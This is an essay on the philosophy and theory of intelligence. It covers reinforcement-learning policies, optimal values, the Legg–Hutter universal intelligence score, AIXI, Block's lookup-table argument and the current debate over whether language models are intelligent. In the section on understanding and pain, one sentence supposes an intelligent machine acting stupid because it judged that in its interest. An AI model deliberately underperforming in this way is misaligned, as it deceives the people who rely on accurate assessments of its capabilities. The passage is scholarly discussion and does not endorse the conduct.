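# Can an objective upper bound on intelligent behaviour be defined without assuming a mechanism?

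## What the question asks

An upper bound on intelligent behaviour is a level of performance that no agent can exceed, whether it is a program, a circuit, an animal or a person. The question is whether anyone can define such a bound without making a hidden choice that decides the answer. This is a problem in agent foundations (the theory of idealised decision-makers) and in the philosophy of mind.

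Several people have thought the answer is yes. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a numerical score for any agent and identified the agent that scores highest. Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, considered that maximum subjective and offered "objective upper bounds for intelligent behaviour" of another kind. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a looser answer in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that circulates in transcript as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*. He first compared the question to asking for an upper bound on strength, then allowed that, once somebody fixes a goal, there probably is an optimal way to turn inputs into outputs, though nothing in the physical universe could run it.

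### Policies and what they earn

Most work on the question uses the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an *action*, and the environment sends back an *observation* and a *reward*, a number for how well things are going. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

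In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. The guess (0, 1 or 2) is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is both coins, or a dollar, for a right guess and zero for a wrong one. Legg and Hutter deliberately convey the goal only through the reward, because one can reward a dog or an arbitrary machine even when one can't explain the task to it in words.

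A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Formally, it is a function π: (A × E)* → A, where A is the set of actions, E is the set of observation-and-reward pairs, and the star means "finite sequences of any length". For example, "always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "count the results so far and guess whichever total has come up most". Some papers, such as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), let the rule give probabilities over actions instead. An environment gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action.

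A function only pairs inputs with outputs, so two agents that would act alike after every possible history have the same policy, even if one is a line of code and the other a person at a keyboard. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish the abstract "agent function" from the "agent program" that implements it on a particular machine. Many programs can implement the same function, and some functions can't be implemented by any program. Legg and Hutter count those functions as agents too.

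Comparing policies takes one more step, because a policy earns a stream of rewards and a comparison needs a single number. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 for good. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer draws level at round 640 and leads ever after. Which is better depends on how much later rewards count, and the usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps away as about 0.004. The *value* of a policy in an environment is then

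V = (1/Γ) × the expected sum of γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards and Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + … rescales the result. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value.

### Three demands

The definition must set an upper bound on intelligent behaviour, assume no mechanism, and be objective. People often conflate these requirements, but a proposal can easily meet one and miss another.

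A bound that assumes no mechanism ranges over policies, not over programs for some machine. Russell and Subramanian's own standard, bounded optimality, ranges over programs. For example, a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament conditions. A best program exists because the number of programs is finite, and Christiano makes the same point about the best set of 10⁴⁰ operations. But this bound is specific to that computer and changes when the owner adds memory. The best *function* is defined without reference to the computer, and usually no program on the computer implements it, because computing a move takes time. This is the drawback of a mechanism-free bound. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, the ideal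 policy maximises reward without taking the agent's own computation into account.

Legg and Hutter call a test objective if it does not appeal to subjective assessments such as the opinions of human judges. An equation easily meets this standard, but the question here requires more. The bound must also stay the same when someone changes an arbitrary choice, such as a coding language, a way of dividing up tasks, or a parameter. The discount factor, γ, is one such parameter. Legg and Hutter wanted one definition rather than a family of them, so they removed γ by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The preference for earlier or later rewards is then built into each environment, so nobody has to set it from outside.

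That leaves the demand for an upper bound, which is easiest to see in a case where it is clearly met.

### One known environment

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who chooses pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. For illustration, pizza earns 1 on the first night or after pasta, and 0.6 after pizza. Pasta earns 0.5 on the first night or after pizza, and 0 after pasta. The value of γ is 0.9.

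| Policy | Rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta every night | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 … | 0.050 |
| Pizza every night | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 … | 0.640 |
| Alternate, pasta first | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 … | 0.737 |
| Alternate, pizza first | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 … | 0.763 |

Checking single departures from alternation is enough to rule out the infinitely many other policies. After a pizza night, alternating is worth 0.737 from then on, while a second pizza followed by a return to the pattern is worth 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.737, or 0.723. After a pasta night, alternating is worth 0.763 and a second pasta 0.687. On the first night, pizza is worth 0.763 and pasta 0.737. No single departure does better than alternating, and because rewards are discounted, no combination of departures does either. So 0.763 is the ceiling for anything that could choose a dinner, whatever its mechanism. The ceiling depends on γ, however. At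 γ = 0.2, the future matters so little that pizza every night is better, at 0.920 compared with 0.917 for alternating.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the discount weights have a finite sum, then every environment has an optimal policy. Lattimore and Hutter's proof treats two policies as close if they act alike for a long time before they first differ. Up to any fixed date there are only finitely many distinct ways to behave, so the space of policies is compact, which means roughly that any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. Close policies also have close values. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), if two policies agree for the first k steps, their values differ by at most the share of discount weight that falls after step k. For the diner,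 fifty evenings of agreement leave a gap of at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Value is therefore a continuous function on a compact space, so some policy attains its maximum. Several policies may do so, as *AIXIjs* (2017) notes, but they all have the same value.

If the conditions are relaxed, there can be an upper bound but no maximum. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's environments, the agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or take a one-off reward. The reward is (t+1)/(t+2) after t waits, so it is 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one wait and 3/4 after two. If each wait also multiplies the reward by 0.9, the best plan is to wait twice, which gives 0.6075, compared with 0.6 for one wait and about 0.583 for three. Without this discount, waiting once more before taking the reward always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing. There is therefore no best policy, although no policy can get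 more than 1.

Here 1 is a *supremum*, the lowest level that no policy exceeds, and policies approach it without reaching it. The same can happen when there are infinitely many actions, or when policies are restricted to those a computer could carry out. Leike and Hutter prove that these restricted policies can get arbitrarily close to the top Legg–Hutter score but never equal it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the optimal value of an environment as a supremum over policies, so no policy has to reach it. The distinction matters little for the present question, because a limit that policies can only approach is still an upper bound.

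### When the environment is unknown

So a bound exists that ranges over all policies and is fixed once the environment and the discounting are given. Why doesn't this settle the question?

Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins each note by saying "yes". By the thirteenth round any sensible player says "yes" without thinking, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player following the optimal policy for this environment would say "no" in that round only, although nothing in the history reveals the danger, and would look either clairvoyant or dim and lucky. Leike and Hutter object more generally that following a policy optimal for one environment requires knowing in advance which environment it is. A machine that played perfect chess and could do nothing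 else would also reach the upper bound for chess, but few people would call it the most intelligent thing possible. Intelligence should show across many environments, or in one that the agent does not yet know.

Two environments are enough to cause a problem for a single ceiling, because there may be no policy that does as well as possible in both. In the coin game, suppose the coins may be fair or may each land heads 90% of the time. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins half the time and a guess of two heads wins a quarter of the time. With the biased coins, one head wins 18% of the time and two heads 81%. A policy can watch the tosses and adapt, but it makes its first guess before any toss, when the history is empty, so it has to guess the same way in both games. Guessing one head falls short of the best possible with biased coins, guessing two falls short with fair coins, and mixing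 the guesses at random falls short with both.

This leaves a *frontier*, the set of policies that no other policy beats. One policy beats another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Policies on the frontier are usually called Pareto optimal. Dominitz and Manski (2025) reach this point from economics in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that nearly everyone agrees a decision-maker should discard options that another option beats in this way, but that there is no uniquely optimal way to choose among the rest. They quote Ferguson, who in a 1967 textbook called situations with a best decision rule "rare and uninteresting". Defining a frontier requires no arbitrary weighting and no mechanism, but it doesn't set a single level of performance as the bound, and if the set of environments is rich enough, every policy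 may be on the frontier.

To get a level back, we have to combine the environments, and the obvious way is a weighted average. In the coin game, the player sees the coins whatever the guess, so experimenting gains nothing and the best first guess depends only on the weights. It is one head if the fair coins carry more than about 72% of the weight, and two heads otherwise. The averaged ceiling also depends on the weights. Weights fixed before any evidence comes in are a *prior*. On the standard Bayesian view, which *Solomonoff induction* (2026) sets out, a prior expresses assumptions about how to learn from experience, and nobody can justify those assumptions in any absolute sense.

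The best-known attempt to find a privileged prior gives more weight to simpler environments, so it needs a measure of simplicity, which it bases on computers. A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer in which a head moves along an endless tape one square at a time, following a finite table of rules about what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with only two working rules. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and goes back to state 1, so it prints 0101… for ever. A *universal* Turing machine can read the rule table of any other Turing machine from its tape and do what that machine would do, so it is a general-purpose computer and the table is its program.

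The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. An environment can be written as a program, so it also has a complexity, K. Legg and Hutter give it the weight 2⁻ᴷ, which halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of ten bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with twenty bits has a weight of about one in a million.

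Dominitz and Manski see no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. A second worry is the choice of *reference machine*, the universal machine used to measure how simple each environment is. The agent in this scheme is still only a policy, with no assumed mechanism, but the choice of machine is harmless only if the upper bound does not depend on it.

### A bound without a definition

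None of this requires a settled definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also collected more than seventy other definitions, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks their own among the closest to a consensus.

A definition of intelligence has to classify every case correctly, including the odd ones in the middle of the scale, whereas an upper bound only has to be a limit that nobody can exceed. Someone who insists that a diner who alternates pizza and pasta by reading a card on the fridge shows no intelligence still has to accept that nobody can score above 0.763. A good concept may also have no upper limit, as Christiano's comparison with strength illustrates.

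Defining a bound does not show that its scale is relevant to intelligence. If value, or some average of values, does not track intelligence, then its maximum is only a limit on earning rewards. Anyone who calls it a limit on intelligence has to hold that behaviour is at least a large part of what intelligence is, which a number of philosophers have denied.

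## Whether behaviour is enough for intelligence

The modern case that behaviour is enough begins with *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. He treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a machine might think so differently from a person that the judge could identify it.

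"Intelligence" in this debate means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) says that people who accept the test think of intelligence as something like fluency in Italian. Being fluent is just speaking the language well, so nobody can fake an hour of perfect Italian. A cold, however, has a hidden cause as well as symptoms, so a child can fake one to get out of school.

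### The definition at its strongest

A record of past success is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because even a machine that typed at random would have a minute chance of producing an hour of good conversation. Judges are also easy to fool. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of two hundred lines of BASIC that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

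Block strengthened the behavioural definition before trying to refute it. He removed the judge by assuming that a "sensible" reply can be defined without circularity. He replaced the record of past replies with a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever the other party might have said. He then changed "disposition" to "capacity", because a clever person who is paralysed or playing dumb won't reply sensibly but still has the capacity to. Under the repaired definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

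If this definition is right, whether a system is intelligent depends only on the policy it can follow, and its internal workings matter only through their effect on that policy.

Shieber proposes testing a machine on randomly chosen conversations to gather evidence about how it would handle those nobody has tried. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for a hundred conversations and one in 10²⁷ for a thousand. So a test can support a claim about the whole range of inputs, although it can't prove one.

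### Block's argument

Block argues that even this capacity is not enough. His argument has four premises:

1. If the behavioural definition is true, anything that has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. A machine that does nothing but look up stored conversations could have this capacity.
3. Such a machine is not intelligent.
4. A definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so one possible counterexample refutes it.

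Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*.

Block's machine takes its replies from a stored list of conversations. People can type only so much in an hour, so there are finitely many typed conversations of that length. A very large and clever team could in principle list every one in which everything one party says is sensible. To keep the character consistent, the team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. A smaller version stores a tree with one reply to each remark the judge could make at each point. In Block's view,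 either machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

He extends the argument from typing to behaviour in general. An intelligent Martian could have eyes like movie cameras that pass on grids of black and white dots. There are finitely many such grids, and finitely many sequences of them in a given time, so a big enough table could hold a response to each sequence. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version that replaces a person's brain with a computer full of spreadsheets. Each row of the open sheet holds a pattern of signals from the body's senses, a pattern to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. If the entries are correct, the body acts just as it would have with its brain.

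Block's version of psychologism is quite weak. He claims only that some kinds of information processing are too poor to count as intelligent. Psychologism sounds like prejudice in favour of human brains, but Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because they process information differently from us.

### The size of the table

Block responds to the objection that his machine is too big to exist using an old estimate by the psychologist George Miller of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences. He assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour-long conversation contains a hundred sentences. The tree needs fewer entries than there are possible conversations, because the judge's fifty sentences determine the machine's fifty. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*,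 allows the judge up to 500 characters a turn, with most words drawn from the 10,000 most common.

| Table | Possibilities per turn | Turns that vary | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's list | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Block's tree | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ |
| McDermott's tree | 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ | 50 | about 10¹⁸⁴⁰⁰ |

McDermott puts the last total at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but multiplying his figures gives rather more. One turn of his conversation already has more branches than there are cubic Planck lengths in the observable universe, about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵. The Planck length is roughly the scale at which ordinary notions of distance stop applying. The table also has to store timings, because a judge would notice if Aunt Bertha didn't take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

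### Whether its impossibility matters

Shieber uses these sizes to argue for the Turing test. He assumes that every cube of space one Planck length across could hold one bit, a large overestimate, and calculates that the whole universe could hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation it covers, so the longest conversation that could fit contains log₂(10²⁰⁰) bits, or about 660. At about five bits per word and 200 words a minute, that is about 40 seconds of talk.

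His follow-up, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), lowers the limit to 37 seconds. A memory the size of the universe would answer far too late because signals need time to cross it, and allowing for this delay lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. If a region's storage depends on its surface area rather than its volume, as work on quantum gravity suggests, the limit is 18 seconds. For a store one mile in radius that held a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds.

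The result changes little even if the estimate of the universe's storage capacity is far too low. If the universe held 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more than Shieber first allowed, a lookup table could still sustain a conversation for only about four minutes. An hour of conversation would need roughly 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since the behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the physical limits on information hold however finely matter divides, but he accepts Block's main point that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, because the machine is conceivable. He therefore amends the definition so that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply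 sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Given the physical limits, repeated tests of a minute or more can show that a machine meets this condition, with only a tiny chance of error.

Limiting storage rescues the test but gives up the purely behavioural definition, because the limit is a condition on the mechanism. Behaviour becomes extremely good evidence of intelligence, but intelligence no longer consists in it. Block had anticipated this change and called it a capitulation. He also found it hard to say how strict the condition should be. Human brains may only postpone exponential growth in storage for long enough, so they may fail if the condition rules out such growth altogether. If postponing it is enough, a trimmed-down version of his machine might pass.

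The appeal to physics is also a problem for anyone who wants a bound over all policies. AIXI, the policy with the highest Legg–Hutter score, is uncomputable, so no physical system could run it either. If the table is irrelevant because nobody could build it, it is hard to see why AIXI should be relevant.

### Whose intelligence it is

If the table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and Block says all the intelligence the machine shows is theirs. He doesn't think this is true of every machine. If programmers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, what it did with them would be its own. The table is more like a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

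A defender of behaviour can accept all of this and conclude that the test worked, because the judge detected real intelligence, although it belonged to the programmers. McDermott develops this argument through a series of cases. If a hidden actor types Aunt Bertha's replies, that is plainly cheating. If a crowd of actors instead records an answer to each remark the judge could make next, and the machine plays back the right one, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The same is true if the actors work two remarks ahead, or three, or a whole hour. The recording never becomes the machine's own performance, so McDermott disqualifies any table made this way.

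The drawback is that intelligence then depends on where the replies came from, which can differ between two systems with identical policies. Block's argument also does not require the table to have builders. In a footnote, he says that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

McDermott then describes a way to build the table that involves no actors. Suppose somebody has written a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. It repeatedly reads a remark, works out a reply from stored beliefs, and updates those beliefs. The test lasts an hour, so this loop can run only so many times. An automatic optimiser could write the loop out in full, with a branch for each remark the judge might make, and compute in advance whatever each branch would have computed. Once it has done this for every turn, the program no longer contains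 beliefs or reasoning. It is just a list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed X and then Y, print Z", which is Block's table. Compilers routinely make changes of this sort, and none of these changes alters any reply. Anyone who thinks the original program was intelligent but the table is not would need to say which step removed the intelligence.

McDermott finds no plausible point at which the intelligence is lost, and concludes that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence without further argument. This is a good reason not to treat the matter as obvious, but it doesn't show that the table thinks. The steps preserve the replies but not the processing, which is what Block thinks matters, and many small changes to the processing can add up to a large one. The optimiser also has to work through Bertha's reasoning for every possible conversation before the test begins, so one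 could say that the thinking took place then. McDermott also has to assume that a program of the right kind could have a mind, so his argument starts from a claim about mechanism.

### Accuracy and learning

Another response is that giving the right answers, as the table does, is not the same as being intelligent. Bakshi (2026) reports in *What General Intelligence Requires* that the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 for measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience, rather than how well it performs. Bennett takes a similar view. The table acquires no skills, since every entry is there from the start.

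This describes well what seems to be missing, but it doesn't distinguish the table's behaviour from an intelligent speaker's. McDermott gives the example of a judge who types "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later. A complete table has separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, each containing the right answer. From outside, the machine appears to have learned the name from a single mention. It would also appear to learn a card game that the judge invented and explained in the first ten minutes. If "efficient learning" means doing well after few examples, it is a property of the policy, and the table has it as much as the person it imitates.

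To exclude the table, the measure has to penalise a system for what it contained before the learning began. McDermott mentions roughly this proposal from Dowe and Hájek, who suggest that a machine should pass the test and also be of reasonable size, so that it must have compressed what it knows about the world. That seems a sensible requirement for an intelligent machine, but a machine's size is again a fact about its mechanism, and a bound defined over policies leaves it out.

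### Whether the intuition begs the question

Much of the argument depends on the premise that the table is not intelligent. Block treats this as evident once one knows how the machine works, and McDermott observes that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees. But someone who believes that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly will reject the premise, and may complain that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligence".

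Block replies that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading behaviour. We think the man who beats or draws with grandmasters is a genius until we find out how he does it, and then we change our minds without feeling that we have redefined intelligence. Block says the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits that he can't say much more about it, but compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it counts paper clips as alive, which one can do without having a better definition.

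The comparison only works if this case is as clear as that of the paper clip. McDermott suspects that it seems clear because people picture a clerk running a finger down a list, see that the clerk understands nothing, and conclude the same about the whole system. A computer is not a person following instructions, and it isn't obvious which part of it to compare with a person. Intuitions are also weak guides to an object with 10¹⁸⁴⁰⁰ parts. Block concedes elsewhere in the paper that intuitions about people made of tiny people are easy to manipulate, although he thinks the intuition in this case has a good source, the extreme simplicity of the lookup.

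There are two more direct ways to reject the premise. The first is in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, which agrees that his lookup table lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. This would save the behavioural definition without calling the table intelligent. But it requires some defect in the behaviour, and Block can answer by giving the table whatever is missing, including a body.

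Pelczar accepts that a system with the same input-output properties as a human brain thinks whatever the brain thinks, regardless of its internal wiring. He describes this as a minority position, the dominant view being that the organisation between input and output also matters. Even he doesn't ignore mechanism completely, because he locates the relevant inputs and outputs at the surface of the brain rather than at the skin, which requires specifying where the brain ends.

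So the premise is plausible but not proved. A behaviourist can consistently reject it by accepting that an enormous lookup table is intelligent. None of the more moderate replies both defines intelligence by behaviour alone and excludes the table.

### Understanding and pain

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is one of two better-known thought experiments that often come up in the same discussion. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he passes back fluent replies by following the book's rules for matching one set of shapes with another. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. His argument applies to many more systems than Block's, since the rule book could be as sophisticated as anyone likes. Block doesn't accept the general conclusion, and thinks that some systems that only manipulate symbols are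 intelligent.

Hilary Putnam's "super-super-spartans" are people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. We can also imagine perfect actors who show every sign of pain but feel none. Together, these cases suggest that pain is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain behaviour, and so that no behavioural definition of pain will work.

The spartans, who feel pain but don't show it, are a case about experience. Similarly, an intelligent machine might act stupid because it decided that doing so was in its interest, but it would still have the capacity for intelligent behaviour, so a definition based on capacity would count it as intelligent. The opposite case is harder to apply to intelligence. Someone who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, but it is harder to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block offers the lookup table as an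 example. The Chinese Room concerns understanding, and it bears on intelligence only if one thinks that intelligence requires understanding.

### The dispute over language models

Language models have made the question practical. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, argued that it does. It cited a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. It also cited gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, and hypotheses that experiments had since confirmed.

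The comment's method is behavioural. As Johnson writes for the University of California, the four authors look for increasingly demanding evidence, as we do with people, rather than relying on one decisive test. The evidence starts with ordinary conversation and literacy, then moves to expert performance across several fields, and then to revolutionary discoveries that few humans make. The authors judged that language models had already reached the expert level. They also argued that many features of human thinking are inessential to general intelligence, and they criticised the habit of predicting that machines will fail at whatever is just beyond their current abilities, calling it "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

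Other writers that year were less willing to infer thought from performance. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed why AI does not think or reason as humans do and how to measure machine cognition better. Antipov (2026), in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (roughly, "Is AI intelligent at all?"), reported that five scientists had failed to agree on what counts as intelligence, and that a linguist had explained why coherent speech is not enough to prove thought. Bakshi argued that benchmark results cannot show that a system has the structure general intelligence requires.

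*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests of how well 37 AI agents could imitate people in tasks ranging from conversation to judging colours.

The sceptics make two different objections. Some think that the tests cover too little and that a wider sample of tasks would expose failures. More testing can settle that disagreement, because it is about what the models can do. Others think that no behaviour would be enough for intelligence. The complaint about retreating predictions is fair against people who keep forecasting failures, but it doesn't apply to Block's argument, in which the machine gets everything right.

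Block's argument gives no reason to think that language models are unintelligent. If Shieber's calculation is right, a model that can talk sensibly for an hour on any topic can't be looking up its replies in a complete list of conversations. Block did suggest that a small table plus "a bag of tricks" might do as well as most people. McDermott objects that nobody has found a way to shrink the table much without doing serious research on how to represent knowledge and follow a conversation. It is unclear why methods that depend on such research should count as tricks.

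Some of the disagreement is about consciousness. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed, based on conversations with the company's LaMDA model, that it was sentient. According to Pelczar, Block responded that the only systems we are sure are sentient run mainly on electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to assume this was unimportant. This is a much stronger demand on mechanism than Block made in 1981, but it concerns sentience. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

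### What this does to a bound

Block's argument doesn't undermine the idea of a best policy. It depends on very different mechanisms being able to share a policy, since the table has to match an intelligent speaker reply for reply. A table filled with the actions of an optimal policy would perform optimally until its entries ran out, and finite tables can come arbitrarily close to the highest Legg–Hutter score.

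If Block is right, a system could behave as well as possible without being intelligent, so reaching the upper bound would not show that it is intelligent. It might even be that only unintelligent mechanisms can reach the bound, and that anything that has to think, learn and forget always falls slightly short. The bound would then still hold for intelligent systems, but it would be looser than it could be.

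A more serious problem for a bound is that "sensible" may have no definition that doesn't appeal to intelligence. Block let his opponents assume that one exists, though he thought this very doubtful, and his argument works whatever the definition is. But a bound on behaviour needs a standard of what counts as behaving well, even if it leaves out the mechanism.

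## Scoring a policy across all computable environments

Reward gives a standard of good behaviour that makes no reference to being sensible or intelligent. Legg and Hutter arrived at it by comparing ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Most of these described an individual dealing with something outside itself, some kind of success, and circumstances that the individual can't fully know in advance. That led to their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they turned into a score for any policy π:

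Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum has one term for each environment μ in a set E. V(π, μ) is the policy's value in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The symbol Υ is a capital upsilon.

The formula has no separate term for goals, because the rewards are part of the environment. A maze with cheese in the north corner and the same maze with cheese in the south corner are two different environments.

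### Which environments count, and for how much

E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter wanted the set to be as large as possible, but most ways of assigning probabilities to observations and rewards have no finite description, so nobody could run them as a test. Environments in E can still involve chance, because a program can state the probability of heads even though it can't predict a long run of coin tosses. According to Legg and Hutter, a computer could simulate every law of standard physics in this sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar assumption widely accepted, though it mentions Roger Penrose's proposal that explaining consciousness may take new and possibly uncomputable physics.

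Since E is infinite, positive weights on its members can have a finite sum only if they shrink along the list, so all but a few environments must count for very little. Legg and Hutter follow Occam's razor and give simpler environments more weight. They point out that intelligence tests also favour simplicity. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Dominitz and Manski are unpersuaded, and cite Sterkenburg's recent defence of the razor from learning theory, which doesn't assume that the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true.

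Unequal weights answer one objection, raised by some critics, that the "no free lunch" theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Those theorems show that no method does better than any other when performance is averaged equally over all problems, so they don't apply when some problems carry more weight.

An environment's weight depends on how long a description it needs, not on how hard it is. An environment that needs a long description but gives the full reward whatever the agent does has a tiny weight, even though every policy is optimal in it.

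### A score worked out by hand

Suppose there are only three environments. Each offers one choice between left and right, pays a reward and ends. The complexities are invented.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Going left scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 0 + 0.125 × 0.2, or 0.275. Going right scores 0.225. Right is better in two of the three environments, but left scores higher overall because A has a shorter description. An agent that knew which environment it was in could score 0.475, but a policy has to make the same first choice in all three, as in the coin game, so the upper bound is 0.275.

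If each environment now runs for two rounds and we count the average of the two rewards, always going left still scores 0.275. A better policy goes left first, stays with left if that earned 1, and otherwise switches to right. It averages 1 in A and 0.5 in each of the others, for a score of 0.375. Starting with right and then correcting scores 0.35. The formula therefore favours learning, even though it has no separate term for it.

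Nobody can calculate the scores, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but Legg and Hutter argue informally that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude learner that tracks which action brought the most reward after each observation should score higher. That learner can't discover that a game rewards alternating between two actions, so one that also considers its previous action should do better still.

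Both of these learners fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, while climbing gives none but allows a slide down that gives a much larger one. Over two rounds, climbing and then sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting, so an agent that looks two steps ahead does better than one that considers only the next reward. Legg and Hutter aren't sure where people would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, which most computable environments don't provide.

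### AIXI

A policy's weighted average value across environments equals its value in a single environment that picks one of them at random, according to the weights, and then behaves like it. If the weights add up to less than 1, as they do in the example, the remainder is assigned to an environment that gives no reward. This combined environment is the *universal mixture*, ξ, and a policy's score is its value in ξ.

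The mixture ξ therefore replaces the unknown environment with a single known one, which has an optimal policy given discounting and the other conditions set out earlier. AIXI is that policy. It has the maximum score by construction, because a policy's score is its value in ξ. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) first defines the best agent for a known environment, then substitutes the mixture for that environment to obtain AIXI.

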